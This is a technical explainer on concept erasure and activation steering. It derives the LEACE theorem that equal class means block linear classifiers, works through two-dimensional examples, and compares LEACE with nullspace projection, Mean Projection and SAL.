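# Mean-matching as a shared criterion for concept erasure and activation steering

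## What erasure and steering do to a model's representations

Concept erasure and activation steering both edit a neural network's representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Erasure changes them so that a simple classifier can no longer use them to tell whether the input has some property, for instance whether a biography describes a man or a woman. Steering changes the representations of one kind of input to resemble those of another. A developer might use it to move a language model from a state that leads to toxic text to one that leads to harmless text. Erasure developed mainly in work on fairness, and steering mainly in work on controlling what language models write. In their most common forms, both require the two kinds of input to have the same average representation after the edit.

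### Representations, classes and class means

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on. The list computed for an input at some layer is the input's representation at that layer, written $x$. It is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per position of the text in its smallest version and 1,600 in its largest. Since a text has many positions, getting a single vector for the whole text means choosing one position's vector or taking an average. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses the last layer's vector at the final position, because in models of this type only the final position's vector is computed from the entire text.

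A single coordinate of a representation vector seldom has an obvious meaning, but directions in the space often do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that truthfulness, refusal and sentiment each correspond to a direction, so that moving a representation along that direction makes the property stronger or weaker. Most methods in this field depend on this being at least roughly true.

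A concept label $z$ comes from outside the model. For example, people may have rated sentences as toxic or not, or a program may have inferred the gender of a biography's subject from the pronouns. Inputs with the same label value form a class, and the prevalence $p$ of a class is its share of the data. Two classes form two clouds of points in the representation space, usually with considerable overlap.

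The class mean is the centre of one cloud, the coordinate-by-coordinate average of all representations in that class:

$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z = c].$$

The class mean is also called the class-conditional or concept-conditional mean. Subtracting one class mean from the other gives the mean difference $\delta$, the vector between them. The covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of representations. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates. Each off-diagonal entry is positive if two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relation. One can compute this matrix within a class, around that class's mean, or over all the data, around the overall mean. The overall matrix reflects the distance between the class means as well as the spread within each class.

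A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of $x$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies $x$ by whether the total exceeds a threshold. In two dimensions, its decision boundary is a straight line. Preventing linear classifiers from recovering a concept is useful even though they are simple, because many neural classifiers end in a linear layer. If no linear classifier can recover gender from the representation that enters this last layer, the layer cannot use gender either.

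A loss function scores a classifier's prediction against the true label, giving higher numbers to worse predictions. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their two losses. Squared error is convex. For example, if the true label is 1, the predictions 0 and 1 have losses of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while the prediction halfway between them has a loss of only 0.25. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is also convex. The error rate is not, because it jumps at the decision boundary, so the theory of erasure uses loss rather than accuracy. The natural baseline is a constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every input. Under squared error with labels 0 and 1, its best answer is the proportion of examples in class 1.

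An affine map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, $f(x) = Ax + b$. Examples include shifting every point by the same amount, flattening a cloud of points onto a plane, and reflecting the cloud in a plane. Affine maps are popular partly because, as Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *MidSteer*, a developer can fold them into the model's existing weights, so the edit adds no extra computation when the model runs.

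### Erasure, from word lists to biographies

The standard test case for erasure comes from De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the first sentence, a task similar to one that recruiting software has to do. For each occupation they measured the true positive rate (TPR) gap, which is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier recognised correctly, minus the same share for men. With the simplest representation, a record of which words occur, the gap had a correlation of 0.85 with the percentage of women in the occupation. Such a classifier tends to overlook women most in occupations where they are already a minority, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a pool of candidates even more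 male than the occupation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies. The gaps shrank, but the correlation fell only to 0.74, because other words in a biography are also associated with gender. Erasure therefore edits the vector instead of the text. It is used in interpretability as well as fairness. Researchers remove a concept from a model's representations and observe how the model's behaviour changes, to estimate how much the model relied on that concept.

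The idea began with word embeddings, which assign every word a fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting vectors in this embedding solves analogies, because the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". It is also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father, found the one direction that best accounted for the ten differences, and removed each gender-neutral word's component along it.

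Hand-picked directions miss much of the information about a concept in the data. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the differences of ten gendered word pairs from an embedding, and a linear classifier still separated male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7% accuracy. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, learns the directions instead. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes from every vector the component that the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until none does better than guessing. Removing ten directions learned this way reduced the accuracy to 54.4%.

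The procedure can take many rounds, and for a two-valued concept each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on the language model BERT's representations of the biographies. The root-mean-square TPR gap across occupations fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. Two years later, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection, along the line between the two class means, hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the rest of the space less. This strongly suggested that the class means were what mattered for erasure.

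### Steering, from single sentences to class averages

Singh and colleagues observe that erasing the concept of toxicity from a model may leave it unable to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, which could lead it to produce more toxic text. A developer who wants polite output needs the model to keep this distinction, so the aim is instead to move the representations of toxic text to where those of non-toxic text lie.

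The term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters's *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They left the weights of a small GPT-2 unchanged and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make the model produce a particular sentence when added to its internal states. They found one for most sentences. They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive Yelp reviews and those of 100 negative ones, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. With a multiple of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Larger multiples often made the output less fluent, and the model began to repeat itself.

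In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered a model without the search. They ran it on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the internal states for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the scaled result at one layer while the model was writing. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic continuations, the same kind of intervention lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an open language model, from 0.134 to 0.112 and made the text somewhat less fluent. The effect is modest, but the method needs no training and can use as few as two prompts.

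A single pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate of a concept, so researchers now often use the difference between two class means, computed over many labelled examples, as Gaintseva and colleagues do to define the steering vector. Steering is attractive largely because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For some time it was unclear why the mean difference in particular worked. Singh, in *Theoretical and Empirical advances in steering Neural Language Models*, describes it as a heuristic that often succeeded while other reasonable-looking functions failed.

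### The criterion that the two share

Singh and colleagues formally connected concept erasure and activation steering in 2024. They showed that, when only one of the two classes may be altered, the smallest affine edit that meets the mean-matching condition from the erasure literature is to add the familiar mean-difference vector. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) extends the connection beyond affine maps with two networks. One removes the concept from a representation, and the other rebuilds the representation from what remains and a specified value of the concept. Supplying a different value turns erasure into steering.

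A representation is linearly guarded against a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected convex loss on the label than the best constant prediction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when all class means are equal. Any edit that leaves the class means equal is a case of mean matching. Erasure moves every class to a common mean, while the mean-matching form of steering moves only the source class, so that its mean equals the target class's mean. Replacing every representation with zero would make the means equal, but it would also destroy all other information. The methods therefore also require the edit to change the representations as little as possible, usually in average squared distance. For erasure with a single affine map, this leads to the LEACE formula, and for steering, to a shift by the mean difference.

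### A two-dimensional example

A small case makes it possible to follow the methods by hand. Let every representation have two coordinates, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and let the label divide the data into two equally common classes, so that $p = 1/2$. The class means are

$$\mu_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mu_0 = (-1, 0),$$

and both classes have the same within-class covariance matrix,

$$\Sigma_{\text{within}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

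Each cloud is thus an ellipse that leans to the upper right, one centred to the right of the origin and the other the same distance to the left. The overall mean is $(0, 0)$ and the mean difference is

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0 = (2, 0).$$

The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the centres, which for two classes equals $p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$. Here that term adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate and nothing elsewhere:

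$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes differ on average only in $x_1$, but $x_2$ still helps tell them apart. If both classes follow a normal distribution, a classifier that checks only whether $x_1$ is positive is right about 84% of the time, while one that checks whether $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive is right about 88% of the time. Within each class the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so a high $x_2$ suggests that part of a high $x_1$ is ordinary variation within the class. The second classifier corrects for this variation by subtracting $x_2$.

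## Why equal class means are necessary and sufficient to block linear classifiers

In the two-dimensional example, a linear classifier that weighted both coordinates was right about 88% of the time. An erasure method has to edit the two clouds so that no choice of weights helps, but there are infinitely many choices to check. The central theorem of *LEACE* replaces that check with a comparison of the two clouds' averages. The proof is short enough to give in full, and it also shows which kinds of success by a linear classifier the theorem does not rule out.

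### From usable information to guardedness

The definition comes from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Requiring a representation and a concept to share no mutual information would make them statistically independent, so no classifier of any kind could recover the concept. Linear erasure has a weaker goal, so Ravfogel and colleagues used $\mathcal{V}$-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020 and which counts only the information that predictors from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. It is the lowest expected cross-entropy that a predictor can reach without $x$, minus the lowest that a member of the family can reach with $x$. They say that an edit guards the representation against the concept if this difference is below some small number $\varepsilon$ after the edit.

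*LEACE* keeps the idea and changes two things. It considers a whole class of losses where the older definition has cross-entropy alone, and it allows no advantage at all where the older one tolerates an advantage of up to $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathcal{L}(\eta(x), z)$ be the loss of a predictor $\eta$ on an input with representation $x$ and label $z$. The representation guards the label if, for every loss in the class, it makes the best available predictor do as badly as any representation could:

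$$x \in \underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(x'), z)\big].$$

The infimum represents someone choosing the best predictor in the family to recover the label. The maximum is over all representations $x'$ with a finite mean. If cross-entropy is the only loss, this is equivalent to the older condition holding for every positive $\varepsilon$.

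The yardstick for "badly" is the trivially attainable loss, the lowest expected loss of any constant prediction $b$:

$$L_\tau = \inf_{b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b, z)\big].$$

Its value depends on the loss and on how common the classes are. If there are two classes and one contains 90% of the inputs, it is 0.09 for squared error on labels 0 and 1, and about 0.325 for cross-entropy with natural logarithms.

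Linear guardedness is the special case in which the predictors are linear, $\eta(x) = b + Wx$, and the losses are all non-negative functions that are convex in the prediction. With $k$ classes, the predictor outputs $k$ scores and the label is a $k$-entry vector $z$, where $z_j$ is 1 if the input belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $P_j > 0$ be the probability of class $j$, $\mu_j$ the mean input in that class, and $\mu$ the mean over all inputs.

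### Five equivalent conditions

The theorem in *LEACE* states that the following conditions are equivalent, so any one of them implies the other four.

1. Linear guardedness: the representation linearly guards the label.
2. Optimality of constants: for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than $L_\tau$.
3. Equal class means: $\mu_j = \mu$ for every class $j$.
4. Zero cross-covariance: every coordinate of $x$ has zero covariance with every entry of $z$.
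5. Statistical parity: every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

Linear guardedness and the optimality of constant predictors are nearly the same statement. If a representation is zero for every input, any predictor gives the same output for all inputs, so the best achievable loss is $L_\tau$. On any other representation, constant predictors are still available, so the best loss is at most $L_\tau$. The worst case in the definition of guardedness is therefore $L_\tau$, and a representation guards the label when no predictor in the family achieves a lower loss. This argument works for any family of predictors that includes the constants, and it doesn't use linearity or convexity.

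Connecting these two conditions to the class means takes more work, and here linearity and convexity both matter.

### Equal means are sufficient

Suppose all class means equal $\mu$, and take any linear predictor $b + Wx$ and any convex loss. The first step splits the expected loss by class:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + Wx, z)\big] = \sum_j P_j \, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + Wx, j) \mid z = j\big].$$

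Within one class the true label is fixed, so the loss is a convex function of the prediction alone. Jensen's inequality extends the definition of convexity from two points to any average: the average loss over many predictions is at least the loss at the average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction over class $j$ is its prediction at the class mean, $b + W\mu_j$. Hence

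$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + Wx, z)\big] \;\geq\; \sum_j P_j \, \mathcal{L}(b + W\mu_j, j).$$

By assumption $\mu_j = \mu$ for every $j$, so the right-hand side equals

$$\sum_j P_j \, \mathcal{L}(b + W\mu, j).$$

This is the expected loss of a predictor that outputs $b + W\mu$ for every input. No constant predictor has an expected loss below $L_\tau$, so the original linear predictor cannot either. The argument fails for a nonlinear classifier at the Jensen step, because the classifier's average output over a class need not equal its output at the class mean.

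The inequality in the middle holds whether or not the means are equal, and it has a plain reading: a linear predictor never does better on the data than it would if every point sat at the centre of its class. The two-dimensional example gives concrete numbers. Under squared error, the best linear predictor of the label there is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2x_1 - x_2}{7},$$

and its expected loss is $3/28$, or about 0.107, against 0.25 for the best constant. At the class means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ it predicts about 0.79 and 0.21, which would cost only 0.046. The remaining 0.061 comes from the spread of its predictions within each class. If both means moved to the origin, the loss at the centres would rise to 0.25, and the spread could only add to that.

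### Equal means are necessary

Conversely, suppose constant predictors are optimal for every convex loss. Then they are optimal for cross-entropy, and optimality for cross-entropy alone implies that the class means are equal.

For cross-entropy with several classes, the predictor's scores $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k$ become probabilities through the softmax function,

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}},$$

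and the loss is $-\log q_j$ when the true class is $j$. Raising the score $\eta_i$ slightly changes the loss at the rate $q_i - z_i$. If the input does not belong to class $i$, this is positive and the loss goes up. If it does belong, the rate is negative.

The best constant predictor sets $\eta_i = \log P_i$, so that each $q_i$ equals the class probability $P_i$. Now let the predictor depend on $x$ a little. Let $W_i$ be the weights that produce score $i$, all zero at the start. The chain rule gives the rate at which the expected loss changes with them:

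$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W_i}\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathbb{E}\big[(P_i - z_i)\,x\big] = P_i\,\mu - P_i\,\mu_i = P_i\,(\mu - \mu_i).$$

This derivative must be zero at a minimum of the loss. Since $P_i$ is positive, $\mu_i = \mu$ for every class $i$. If some class mean $\mu_i$ differs from the overall mean $\mu$, the derivative is not zero, and moving the weights slightly in the direction $\mu_i - \mu$ lowers the loss.

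In the two-dimensional example, the derivative for class 1 is $(-0.5, 0)$. A classifier can therefore improve on the constant predictor by putting a small weight on $x_1$, but a small weight on $x_2$ alone gives no first-order improvement. The second coordinate helps only by correcting the first, so once the class means are equal, it no longer helps a linear classifier either, even though its correlation with $x_1$ is unchanged.

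*LEACE* derives the result from a lemma that also covers other losses. The lemma requires the loss to have bounded derivatives. It also requires the derivative with respect to the score for class $i$ to be non-zero and the same for every true class other than $i$. Cross-entropy satisfies both requirements.

### Cross-covariance and average scores

The derivative above is a covariance with its sign reversed, and a direct calculation shows why. By definition, the covariance between $x$ and the label entry $z_j$ is $\mathbb{E}[x\,z_j] - \mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]$. The product $x\,z_j$ is zero outside class $j$ and equals $x$ inside it, so its expectation is $P_j\,\mu_j$. Therefore

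$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z_j) = P_j\,\mu_j - P_j\,\mu = P_j\,(\mu_j - \mu).$$

The covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. With two classes and a single label that is 1 in the class of prevalence $p$, the formula becomes $\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)\,\delta$, so the cross-covariance points in the same direction as the mean difference $\delta$. This identity is useful because an affine map $x \mapsto Ax + b$ simply multiplies the covariance by $A$, and because it lets a method find the direction to remove without training a classifier.

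The covariance condition also applies to labels such as age, which have no class means in the ordinary sense. Under squared error, the best linear predictor of age is a constant exactly when age has zero covariance with every coordinate of the representation. *LEACE* notes that its erasure formula therefore applies to continuous labels, provided squared error is the only loss that matters.

If the class means are equal, every linear predictor satisfies statistical parity, because the average of $b + Wx$ over class $j$ is $b + W\mu_j$. Conversely, if every linear predictor has the same average output in every class, then so does the one that returns $x$ itself, so the class means are equal.

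Parity here means equal average scores, which is a bit weaker than the word suggests. A firm that ranks applicants with a linear score and interviews everyone above a cut-off could have equal average scores for men and women and still interview the two groups at different rates.

### A single loss can miss a difference in means

The proof shows sufficiency for each convex loss separately, but it needs only one loss to show necessity, provided that loss is sensitive to any difference in class means. Cross-entropy meets this condition, so if no linear predictor beats a constant under cross-entropy, none beats a constant under any other convex loss.

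A difference in class means does not always let a linear classifier achieve a lower hinge loss, the loss that support vector machines minimise, than a constant score does. With the two classes coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the hinge loss for a score $s$ is $\max(0, 1 - ys)$, which is zero once the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. In a constructed example that is not from any of the papers, let 90% of inputs belong to the common class, $y = +1$. A single feature equals $+1$ with probability 0.6 in the common class and 0.4 in the rare one, and is $-1$ otherwise, so the class means are 0.2 and $-0.2$.

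The best constant score is $s = 1$. It costs nothing on the common class and 2 on the rare one, an expected loss of 0.2. Since the feature has only two values, a linear predictor can choose any score for each value, and the two choices do not interact:

| Feature | Share of all inputs, common class | Share of all inputs, rare class | Best score | Loss contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.08 |
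| $-1$ | 0.36 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.12 |

In both rows the common class outnumbers the rare one, so lowering the score below 1 adds more loss on the common class than it removes on the rare one, and raising it above 1 doesn't reduce the loss. The best linear predictor is therefore constant, with a loss of 0.2, even though the class means differ. Under cross-entropy, however, using the feature lowers the loss from 0.325 to 0.318, because a logistic regression can output the rare class's actual probability, which is about 7% when the feature is $+1$ and 14% when it is $-1$.

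The example depends on the class imbalance. With equally common classes, a score of 0 is among the best constants for hinge loss. The loss has no corner there, so any difference in means gives a direction that lowers the loss, as in the proof for cross-entropy. With unequal classes, the best constant is at a corner of the loss, and a small difference in means is not enough to improve on it. A support vector machine's failure to beat the majority guess on unbalanced data is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been erased.

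In restating the theorem, Singh and colleagues define affine guardedness for one given convex loss and then state that it is equivalent to equal means. The same example shows that this equivalence fails for hinge loss. Their steering results don't depend on the equivalence, because they impose equal means directly as a constraint.

### Accuracy and ranking

Equal means limit how low a linear predictor's convex loss can go. They do not put the same limit on how often the predictor is right. Here is another constructed example. Every input of class 0 has the representation 0. An input of class 1 sits at $+1$ with probability 0.9 and at $-9$ with probability 0.1. Its class mean is

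$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0,$$

so both means are 0 and the representation linearly guards the label. Yet a classifier that answers "class 1" whenever $x > 0.5$ is right on all of class 0 and on 90% of class 1. On balanced data that makes 95%.

Equal class means also don't prevent a linear score from ranking one class above the other. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of class 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen member of class 0, with ties counted as half. A score unrelated to the label has an AUROC of 0.5, but here $x$ itself has an AUROC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative under this measure when group means are equal.

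A probe fitted by logistic regression nonetheless gives the same answer for every input, with 50% accuracy and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The points at $-9$ are rare, but a convex loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With a score of $x - 0.5$, which corresponds to the threshold above, each of these points has a loss of about 9.5, and the expected cross-entropy is 0.93. Answering "50%" every time gives only 0.69. Smaller weights reduce the loss but never bring it below 0.69, because the derivative at zero weight is $P_i(\mu - \mu_i) = 0$ and a convex function has its minimum wherever its derivative is zero. For two classes, cross-entropy is also strictly convex in the score, so any linear probe that makes different predictions has a higher loss.

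Someone who wanted to recover the label could still do so with a linear classifier. If they dropped the points at $-9$ before fitting, logistic regression would separate the rest perfectly, and the resulting threshold would be 95% accurate on the full data.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the class distributions, since the example relies on one class having a long tail on one side. If both classes are symmetric around their shared mean along the direction a classifier uses, a threshold can correctly classify at most half of one class. Its accuracy on balanced data therefore cannot exceed 75%, and the AUROC is 0.5. Without symmetry, moving the rare points further out and making them rarer brings the accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. It can never reach 100%, because if all of one class were above the threshold and all of the other at or below it, their means would differ.

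### Estimation error on new data

The theorem is about the means of a distribution, which researchers estimate in practice from a finite set of labelled examples. If the edit makes the estimated means equal, the five conditions hold exactly for that set but only approximately for unseen inputs. Ravfogel and colleagues define an empirical version of guardedness for finite datasets and leave its precise bounds and guarantees to future research.

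A linear probe falls to chance by construction on the data used to compute the edit, so its failure there doesn't show whether erasure works on new inputs. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) notes that earlier work often used the same examples to estimate the directions to remove and to train the probe, which guarantees zero leakage for LEACE. The paper instead splits the biographies into three separate sets, one for estimating the directions, one for training the probe and one for scoring it.

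He and colleagues estimate how much of the mean difference survives on new data. They work in rescaled coordinates in which each class has variance of about 1 in every direction and no correlations. Suppose the true mean difference is $\delta$, and a fitting sample of $n$ inputs, a share $p$ of them in class 1, yields the estimate $\delta + \xi$. Each coordinate of the error $\xi$ has a variance of about

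$$\frac{1}{np} + \frac{1}{n(1-p)} = \frac{1}{np(1-p)}.$$

The edit removes the direction of the estimate. What remains of the true difference is, apart from its sign, the part of the error perpendicular to that direction, which has $d - 1$ coordinates in a $d$-dimensional space. If the original difference was large compared with the error, the squared length of the remainder is about

$$\frac{d-1}{np(1-p)}.$$

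This formula does not include the strength of the original signal, so an easily detected concept leaves no larger remainder than a fainter one, as long as both stand out clearly from the noise. The remainder shrinks with more data and grows with more dimensions and as the smaller class becomes rarer.

If the classes follow normal distributions, a linear score aimed exactly along the remainder would have an AUROC of

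$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2np(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For representations with 768 numbers and two equally common classes, this works out at about 0.65 with 10,000 fitting examples and 0.55 with 100,000. If only 5% of the 10,000 examples belong to the smaller class, it is about 0.82. He and colleagues call the derivation an order-of-magnitude argument and treat the AUROC as a rough upper reference, because a real attacker has to estimate the direction of the remainder from data of their own.

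Experiments by He and colleagues on hospital chest radiographs suggest that the error is real but the reference value is too high. They used a variant of LEACE that equalises the means separately for images with and without a collapsed lung, then trained a logistic regression to detect whether the patient had a chest tube. Only 170 of the roughly 16,000 images without a collapsed lung show a tube, so the estimate for that group is poor. On representations of new patients from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.651 within this group, compared with about 0.98 from the formula using the group's numbers. When they fitted the edit on the same images they were about to release, the attack's AUROC fell to 0.502.

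A hospital that has labels for every image it shares can do the same, but a developer whose model processes text from new users must instead rely on a fitting sample that is large relative to the number of dimensions and has enough examples of the rarer class.

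## LEACE: erasing a concept by moving every class to the overall mean

Equal class means are the condition for linear erasure, but many edits satisfy it. LEACE is the affine edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change. It requires only the mean of the representations, their covariance matrix and their cross-covariance with the label, so there is no classifier to train. These are all averages, so a program can compute them in one pass through the data.

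### Which affine maps erase

An affine map $f(x) = Ax + b$ multiplies the cross-covariance by $A$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Ax + b,\, z) = A\,\Sigma_{xz},$$

where $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the cross-covariance matrix of $x$ and $z$. Linear guardedness is equivalent to zero cross-covariance, so the map erases the concept exactly when $A\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0$. With two classes, $\Sigma_{xz}$ equals $p(1-p)\,\delta$, and the condition becomes $A\delta = 0$. Two representations that differ by $\delta$ then end up in the same place, and the two class means are such a pair.

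The vectors that $A$ sends to zero form its null space. To erase the concept, the null space must contain $\delta$, or with $k$ classes, every offset $\mu_j - \mu$ of a class mean from the overall mean. These offsets sum to zero when weighted by the class probabilities, so they span at most $k-1$ dimensions. One experiment in *LEACE* erased a word's part of speech, which had 18 possible tags, by removing 17 dimensions from BERT's representations. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the tag more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

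The condition determines what $A$ must discard, but not where the edited representations end up. LEACE uses the map that minimises $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Ax + b - x \rVert^2$ among those that satisfy the condition.

### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

The best $b$ is easy to find. The change that the edit makes to an input is

$$Ax + b - x = (A - I)(x - \mu) + c, \qquad c = A\mu + b - \mu.$$

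The first term has mean zero, so the expected squared length of the change is the expected squared length of the first term plus $\lVert c \rVert^2$. Setting $b = \mu - A\mu$ makes $c$ zero, which leaves the overall mean unchanged.

To find $A$, it helps to whiten the data first. Let $\Sigma$ be the total covariance matrix, computed over all classes together, and let

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

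The whitened vector $w$ has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) For any matrix $M$, the expected squared length of $Mw$ is therefore just the sum of the squared entries of $M$. If we write $B = A\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, then $A(x - \mu) = Bw$ and $x - \mu = \Sigma^{1/2}w$, so the problem is to choose the $B$ with the smallest sum of squared entries in

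$$B - \Sigma^{1/2} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad B\,\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_{xz}\big) = 0.$$

Each row of $B$ is now a separate problem. It should be as close as possible to the matching row of $\Sigma^{1/2}$ while staying perpendicular to the columns of the whitened cross-covariance $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_{xz}$. The solution is an ordinary orthogonal projection. Let $Q$ be the matrix that projects onto the span of those columns. Then $B = \Sigma^{1/2}(I - Q)$, and undoing the whitening gives $A = I - \Sigma^{1/2} Q\, \Sigma^{-1/2}$. With the best $b$, the full map is

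$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\, Q\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu).$$

The formula, read from right to left, centres and whitens the input, extracts the part that covaries with the label, maps that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original input.

The derivation also shows that the constraint forces every eraser to remove the part of $w$ that $Q$ picks out, and that LEACE removes nothing else. Any other affine eraser makes the same change plus an extra one uncorrelated with it. LEACE therefore minimises the mean squared change under any weighting of the directions, and in any single linear score. This is useful when a later layer with fixed weights takes the edited representation as input.

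Singh and colleagues restate the formula with $\Sigma^{1/2}$ where *LEACE* has the whitening matrix $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$. An easily missed footnote explains that they mean the whitening transform. Someone who implements the restatement with the ordinary square root of the covariance still gets an eraser, but generally not the one that changes the representations least.

### The formula for two classes

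For two classes, the whitened cross-covariance has a single direction, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, and the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction is a number, so LEACE moves each point parallel to $\delta$ by some distance. To check the class means, note that $\mu_1 - \mu = (1-p)\,\delta$ and $\mu_0 - \mu = -p\,\delta$. The fraction equals $1-p$ at $\mu_1$ and $-p$ at $\mu_0$, so

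$$r(\mu_1) = \mu_1 - (1-p)\,\delta = \mu, \qquad r(\mu_0) = \mu_0 + p\,\delta = \mu.$$

The score $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the best linear prediction of the label under squared error. LEACE therefore moves an input further the more strongly this prediction favors one of the classes.

In the two-dimensional example, $\mu = (0,0)$, $\delta = (2,0)$ and

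$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.75}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The fraction works out at $(x_1 - 0.5\,x_2)/2$, half the score $2x_1 - x_2$ of the better classifier in that example, divided by 2. Multiplying by $\delta$ and subtracting gives

$$r(x_1, x_2) = (0.5\,x_2,\; x_2).$$

The three steps give the same result. Whitening moves the point $(1, 1)$ to about $(0.58, 0.90)$, projecting then moves it to $(0.21, 0.98)$, and unwhitening to $(0.5, 1)$.

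Every point moves horizontally onto the line $x_1 = 0.5\,x_2$, which is the least-squares regression line for predicting $x_1$ from $x_2$. LEACE has to discard $x_1$, and it substitutes the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from the coordinate that it keeps. The mean squared cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - 0.5\,x_2)^2\big] = 2 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.$$

With the ordinary square root in place of the whitening matrix, the map would be $(-0.25\,x_2,\; x_2)$, at a cost of about 2.31.

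### Orthogonal projection: Mean Projection and SAL

The obvious alternative is to delete the component along $\delta$, which sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* calls this single projection Mean Projection. The mean squared change it makes is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = 2$.

The erasure condition specifies only the direction $\delta$ that has to disappear, not the plane to project onto. Earlier work preferred orthogonal projections because they take each point to the nearest point of a given plane, but when the coordinate along $\delta$ is correlated with the others, a tilted plane is closer to the points on average. Projections onto such a plane are called oblique. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were uncorrelated, LEACE and Mean Projection would be the same.

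Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, generalised orthogonal projection to labels with more than two values. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), uses a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix to find perpendicular directions in the representation space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the label, and projects out the first $k$. With two classes there is one such direction, $\delta$, and SAL reduces to Mean Projection. *LEACE* notes that SAL guarantees linear guardedness if $k$ equals the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, a setting it calls full-rank SAL. Fair PCA, a dimensionality reduction method, meets the same condition with suitable settings.

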